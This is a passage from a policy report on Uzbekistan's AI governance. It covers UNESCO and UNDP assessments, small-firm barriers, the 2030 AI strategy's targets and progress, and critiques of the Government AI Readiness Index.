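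The RAM also assesses whether students learn about AI ethics alongside the technology. UNDP found some relevant teaching before the assessment ended. IT Park University had introduced lessons on responsible use, and universities including Inha used oral examinations and detection software to discourage students from misusing AI. UNDP considered these efforts isolated. They also mostly concern academic honesty, which is only a small part of AI ethics and doesn't cover issues such as discrimination in automated lending.

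Schools received seven new AI teaching guides for the 2026–27 school year, and universities received three. These could bring ethics to far more students, but UZA's report does not describe their contents. The guides and certificates are documented results, while the extra university places and most of the five million trainees are still plans. None of these accounts provides figures for internet and AI use by sex and region, which are needed to judge properly whether access is equal.

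### Small firms and the economy

UNDP's 2025 study provides the most detailed evidence on the economic dimension. It describes the AI law as a draft, so it reflects conditions in the country at roughly the time of UNESCO's assessment. UNDP carried out the study with consultants from StratejAI and the Datasphere Initiative, as part of a joint project with the Ministry of Economy and Finance.

The researchers reviewed laws and strategies, conducted a targeted survey and held 14 interviews of about an hour each. The interviewees came from government, universities, investment funds, AI organisations and startups, and were chosen for their expertise and direct involvement in AI. This is a sensible way to identify problems, but it cannot show how common each one is among small firms, most of which probably have little to do with AI.

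Small firms make up around 92% of Uzbek enterprises and employ about three quarters of the workforce. UNDP groups the barriers they face under finance, infrastructure, skills and regulation.

Startups had little access to finance. Uzbek companies raised $17.5 million in venture capital across 38 deals in 2024, compared with $71 million in Kazakhstan. The average deal was about $460,000, slightly below the $500,000 that UNDP gives as the minimum for bringing a medium-sized AI product to market. Uzbek law also did not recognise convertible notes, a common form of startup investment in which a loan later turns into shares. Banks wanted physical assets as security, but AI startups seldom have many.

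UNDP gives another figure for 2024, $69.5 million in early-stage funding, which UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Aims to Become a Regional Leader in Artificial Intelligence* reports as venture capital. The two totals differ by exactly $52 million, which is what UNDP says Uzum, a large e-commerce and financial company, raised in a single round that year. The lower total therefore probably excludes that round, and it is the better guide to funding for small startups.

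Computing was another large expense. One language technology startup spent $22,000 to $25,000 a month running its models in the cloud, and another $5,000 to $6,000 when it was training them. Rules that keep citizens' data in Uzbekistan added to the cost, because local hosting was sometimes two or three times as expensive as foreign services. Many managers also did not understand what AI could do for their business, which one interviewee considered the most serious obstacle.

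Larger companies had fewer of these problems. At TBC Bank Uzbekistan, automated voice agents handled more than 40% of early-stage loan collection cases, according to UNDP. Wider adoption is not good in itself. A person in debt who receives such a call needs to know that it is automated and how to reach a human.

UNDP recommends that the government regulate AI in stages, starting with guidance and sector-specific rules, and adopt a comprehensive law only once it has evidence of the risks. Obligations should be light for simple chatbots and strict for uses such as credit scoring and medical diagnosis. UNDP also wants government agencies to assess their own ability to manage AI and data, and proposes simpler privacy rules and better systems for sharing data.

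The government has followed only part of this advice. The AI law is limited, which fits a gradual approach. But the ethics rules apply to all organisations and specialists that work with AI, and Kun.uz does not mention lighter duties for low-risk systems. A two-person company with a restaurant chatbot could so have much the same duties as one that supplies AI to hospitals.

UNDP's advice is in some tension with UNESCO's aims, because simpler privacy rules could weaken protection. The government could avoid this by easing the requirement to register databases while introducing a duty to report data leaks. Registration takes a small firm time and money but does little by itself for a person whose data has leaked. A duty to report the leak would help that person more.

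UNDP also proposes a regulatory sandbox for AI, in which companies could test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Uzbekistan has had a general sandbox since November 2023, which covers five sectors, including agriculture and transport, and allows trials of up to three years. The people UNDP interviewed found it slow and too broad, and wanted one that would help them obtain data and test their models.

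The sector has grown since then. IT Park had 240 resident companies working on AI by November 2026, with exports of $75 million, according to the minister's report. UNDP counted more than 60 AI startups in 2025, but the two counts are not comparable because IT Park's residents need not be startups. Neither figure measures AI use by ordinary small firms, any reduction in costs from the new public computing equipment, or the effects on workers whose tasks AI can now do.

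## The assessment's recommendations and the AI strategy to 2030

No public source attributes a specific recommendation to UNESCO's assessment of Uzbekistan. A roadmap should settle which gaps matter most and how to close them, for example whether Uzbekistan needs a new data protection authority or stronger powers for an existing body.

The clearest public hint about the roadmap's possible contents concerns schools. UZA expected the study to analyse digital infrastructure, teachers' skills and regulation in education, but UNESCO's recommendations may be quite different.

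The government's own plans are much better documented. Its AI strategy to 2030 predates the first dated account of the assessment by about ten months, so UNESCO's findings are very unlikely to have shaped it. They could still affect what follows the strategy's action plan, which runs out at the end of 2026. A new plan would be the obvious place to act on a roadmap.

### The strategy

President Shavkat Mirziyoyev approved the strategy on 14 October 2024 in Resolution RP-358. The resolution followed his August decree to carry out tasks from a public dialogue with entrepreneurs, which may explain why so much of the strategy concerns products, services and investment.

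Uzbekistan's president set five priority areas in the resolution: banking and finance, tax and customs, health care, agriculture, and energy. Some of the planned uses carry little risk to individuals, such as forecasting crop yields or demand for renewable energy. Mistakes could do real harm in other uses, such as diagnosing diseases, choosing treatments, predicting suspicious customs operations, and judging whether someone can repay a loan. Banks with state participation have to introduce AI for that last purpose.

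The resolution contains four main targets for 2030:

- AI-based software products and services worth $1.5 billion
- AI in 10% of the services on the government's online services portal
- ten AI research laboratories, along with high-performance computing servers
- a place among the top 50 countries in the Government AI Readiness Index, a ranking by the consultancy Oxford Insights

Several bodies share responsibility for the strategy. One of them, the Ministry of Digital Technologies' AI Center, evaluates AI systems and can also ask state bodies to open their databases for AI development, except where the law protects the data.

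The Center also has to earn money, and the government expects it to finance itself eventually. It can take contract work and sell shares it receives from startups in exchange for technical infrastructure. The Center could end up evaluating a product from a company it partly owns, and the resolution has no rule for that situation.

The resolution promises ethics guidelines. Its one concrete safeguard requires ministries to comply with personal data law, and anonymise data where applicable, when they contribute to a shared "Big Data" database.

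### The decree presented at Samarkand

A later decree added targets, some with shorter deadlines. UzDaily's *President Approves Artificial Intelligence Development Strategy Through 2030* dates it to October 2025, and Yuldoshev's report on the Samarkand event describes its contents. The government is to carry out at least 100 AI projects and set up 15 university AI laboratories by the end of 2026. It is also to bring AI into school and university curricula from the 2026–27 academic year and attract more than $1 billion in foreign investment in AI infrastructure by 2030.

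The decree also provides for a consultative council under the ministry, made up of representatives of government agencies and businesses, Uzbeks living abroad, and foreign experts. Yuldoshev's list of members does not include civil society groups, which would be well placed to report how AI systems affect people with little money or influence.

The steering committee had seen preliminary results by August 2025, so the assessment could have influenced the decree. But no source reports that it did, and the government's strategy already included plans for laboratories, training and computing.

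UNESCO may also have contributed to the ethics rules that took effect in 2026, but their timing is not evidence that it did. UNESCO promotes many of the principles that UZA's *Sun’iy intellekt etikasi* (2026) lists, such as fairness and human oversight, but so do many other organisations. The government had scheduled ethics rules in its 2024 action plan, and Oxford Insights also advised it on the subject. UZA's *AI capacity has increased* reports that their 2024–2026 cooperation programme produced documents on ethical principles, public procurement and data exchange.

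### Progress by late 2026

Most of the latest figures come from the digital minister's November report to parliament, as published by UZA. The strategy's laboratory count comes from an August presidential briefing, *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (President of Uzbekistan, 2026).

| Target | Deadline | Latest public figure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 AI projects | End of 2026 | Work has begun on more than 100 |
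| 15 university AI laboratories | End of 2026 | 3 |
| AI in school and university curricula | 2026–27 | 10 new teaching guides in use |
| Over $1 billion in foreign investment | 2030 | No separate figure |
| $1.5 billion in AI products and services | 2030 | 895 billion soums, from IT Park residents only |
| AI in 10% of online public services | 2030 | No figure |
| 10 AI research laboratories | 2030 | "More than 20", with no explanation of the count |
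| Top 50 in the readiness index | 2030 | 62nd |

The target of 100 projects is probably further from completion than it looks. The decree calls for the projects to be in operation, but the minister reported only that work on them had begun. Some are in public safety, where a mistake could lead the police to the wrong person, so it would help to know which systems are already in use.

The government will almost certainly miss its target of 15 university laboratories, since it had opened three with about five weeks left. The higher number from August probably includes laboratories in companies and research institutes. By that count, the country has already met the strategy's separate target of ten.

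At roughly 12,000 soums to the dollar, IT Park residents' AI services were worth about $75 million, or 5% of the 2030 target. Companies outside IT Park would add to this. Growth has also been slower than officials expected. In August they forecast 2 trillion soums of services and $160 million of exports for the year. The November figures were less than half of both forecasts. The minister's figures may not cover the whole period up to his report, but the gap is large.

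The investment figures are harder to use. Digital Watch's *New digital strategy positions Uzbekistan as emerging AI hub* reports that the country has secured nearly $2 billion for AI and digital projects. That category is much broader than foreign investment in AI infrastructure, and the total may include money that investors have promised but not yet spent.

The ministry launched its new computing capacity in July 2026, missing a deadline of 1 May. Within a month the system was running at 90% of capacity, according to the president's office. This suggests that there was a real shortage of computing, although heavy use is not a measure of the value of the work being done on the system.

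The government has also selected 222 people to advise the heads of regions, districts and cities on AI. Mirziyoyev wants officials to judge these advisers on specific performance indicators. If the indicators mostly count new projects, an adviser will have little reason to advise against a system the district does not need.

### What the government counts and what UNESCO asks

The targets overlap with part of the RAM. New laboratories and computing equipment would improve some of Uzbekistan's answers on the scientific and technical dimensions.

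The overlap is much smaller on rights. The government could meet its target for online public services by adding AI to a tenth of the services on its portal, even if nobody using them knew that a system had profiled them. UNESCO asks whether the government tells people about such profiling. It also asks about ethical checks in procurement and impact assessments before deployment, neither of which would count towards the target of 100 projects.

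Similarly, a course that covers only programming would satisfy the decree, but it would not teach the ethical and technical sides together, which UNESCO asks about.

Giving people a quick way to challenge an automated decision would not count toward any target in the table except the index rank. The government could add targets for such protections that are about as easy to measure as the number of laboratories, like the share of public AI systems with a published impact assessment or the average time an official takes to review a disputed decision.

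### The Government AI Readiness Index

The index target is the only one that depends on an outside organisation's judgement. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who wrote the 2025 edition for Oxford Insights, set out to measure how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. They scored 195 countries on 69 indicators, which they grouped into 14 dimensions and then into six "pillars". Uzbekistan's scores, which are out of 100, vary widely:

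| Pillar | What it covers | Uzbekistan |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | A clear AI policy, resources and international cooperation | 80.50 |
| Governance | Principles and structures to protect rights and society | 79.13 |
| Public Sector Adoption | Testing and expanding AI in government | 64.42 |
| AI Infrastructure | Computing, technical systems and data | 47.05 |
| Development and Diffusion | The AI industry, skills and wider use | 43.83 |
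| Resilience | Managing social, economic, environmental and security risks | 38.04 |

Press reports give other numbers because Oxford Insights published incorrect scores in December 2025 and replaced them in January 2026. UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Improves Its Ranking in Global Government AI Readiness Index*, for example, gives 45.87 for infrastructure and 38.72 for development and diffusion. *Uzbekistan improves position in Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (Ismailov, 2026) gives 88.50 for policy capacity, which is probably a typing error, since UzDaily has 80.5. Uzbekistan ranked 62nd both before and after the correction.

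Uzbekistan ranked 87th in 2023 and 70th in 2024, according to Gov.uz's *Uzbekistan has risen 25 places in two years* (2025). The strategy itself probably contributed to this rise. The old version of the index included a dimension for a government's vision, as UCLA's *Data Critique* explains, and the Tashkent Times listed Uzbekistan among the countries that formalised their AI vision in 2024. By publishing the strategy, the government probably moved closer to one of the strategy's targets before carrying out much of the plan.

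The rise from 70th to 62nd is harder to interpret because Oxford Insights changed its method in between. The 2024 edition had 40 indicators in three pillars and measured something narrower, governments' readiness to use AI in public services. The weighting seems to have changed too. The old index was a plain average of its pillars, but Kazakhstan's six scores for 2025 average 59.6, while its published total is 56.7. Some of Uzbekistan's eight-place rise may be due to the new method, and its rank also depends on how other countries score.

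#### Why a higher rank need not mean better protection

The governance scores are a poor guide to how safe a person is from misuse of AI by the state, although Iida and colleagues write that their measures capture whether governments achieve AI's benefits while upholding people's rights and freedoms. Saudi Arabia scores 93.21 and Finland 84.20. Uzbekistan scores slightly more than Australia and about two points more than Canada. These results make sense if the pillar mainly rewards published principles and formal structures, but they would be very surprising if it measured how well people can defend their rights in practice.

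Uzbekistan does much worse on the World Justice Project's broader index of the rule of law, which in 2025 ranked it 110th of 143 countries on fundamental rights and 120th on open government. It ranked higher on civil justice, at 73rd. None of these rankings is about AI, so they do not prove the governance score wrong. But a person who wants to contest an automated decision needs government information and a court or official willing to rule against the state, and good AI principles are much less useful without these.

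Uzbekistan could also rise in the index without protecting people any better. Infrastructure and industry are among its weakest areas, so more computing equipment and AI companies should raise its total. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) classifies the index under AI development and adoption, separately from indexes of governance and responsibility. The target would do more for people's safety if the government pursued it by raising the country's score on the Resilience pillar, which is about ten points below the world average.

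There is also a conflict of interest. Oxford Insights has advised the Uzbek government on AI since 2024, and Gov.uz's *Uzbekistan Advances 25 Positions in Global AI Readiness Ranking* (2026) presents the higher rank as a result of that cooperation. The two sides have also discussed opening an Oxford Insights presence in Uzbekistan. There is no evidence that the firm scored Uzbekistan generously, and its advice may well have been good. But the government is measuring its success with a ranking produced by its own adviser, which knows which reforms raise a country's score.

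### The case for moving quickly

The government argues for rapid adoption mainly on grounds of efficiency. According to the President of Uzbekistan's website, AI can improve public administration, make better use of resources and raise the quality of services. At the August 2026 briefing, Mirziyoyev added that the technology was developing fast and that the country should adopt advanced systems promptly.

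If a system helps doctors find breast cancer earlier, each year of delay in adopting it harms patients, and a country with few specialists may gain more from it than a rich one. Officials also learn things from running a system that they would not learn from planning one.

The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Uzbekistan* (2025), from the Center for Policy Research and Outreach at Westminster International University in Tashkent, says AI offers the country a "unique opportunity" to diversify its economy and improve public services. But it also points to skills shortages, infrastructure gaps, and legal and ethical concerns such as data governance, and argues that success depends on policies that balance innovation with regulation. The President of Uzbekistan's *The use of artificial intelligence technologies in economic and social sectors* (2025) gives a more confident account, describing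 the strategy and the decree as having "created all conditions" for developing infrastructure and preparing staff.

The shortage of university laboratories supports the researchers' view on skills. New computing equipment has eased one of the infrastructure problems, although nearly all of its capacity was in use within a month. The legal concerns matter most where the state uses AI to make decisions about individuals. The government could reasonably move fast on crop forecasts and more slowly on credit scoring, but both count equally toward its target of 100 projects.

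### The planned ethics forum

Mirziyoyev proposed an international forum on AI ethics when he opened UNESCO's General Conference in Samarkand on 30 October 2025 (Gov.uz, *Uzbekistan Launches Major Initiatives to Strengthen Cooperation with UNESCO*, 2025). The forum was due to meet in Tashkent in September 2026, but officials were still discussing its theme, format and participants at the March talks, according to Dunyo IA.

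There is no public sign that the forum took place or produced a declaration or any other document. Two other events in September are easy to confuse with it. UNESCO and Saudi Arabia opened the fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Riyadh on 15 September, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). Tashkent hosted the Future Intelligence Forum on 23 September, during its annual technology week. Kun.uz's *Toshkentda Future Intelligence Forum 2026 boʻlib oʻtdi* (2026) describes it as a forum on the digital economy, technology and governance, and does not mention UNESCO.

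UZA's account of the minister's November report does not mention the ethics forum either, although it covers international cooperation, including Uzbekistan's decision in July to join 28 other countries in founding the World AI Cooperation Organization. The organisers may have postponed the forum, cancelled it or held it with very little publicity.
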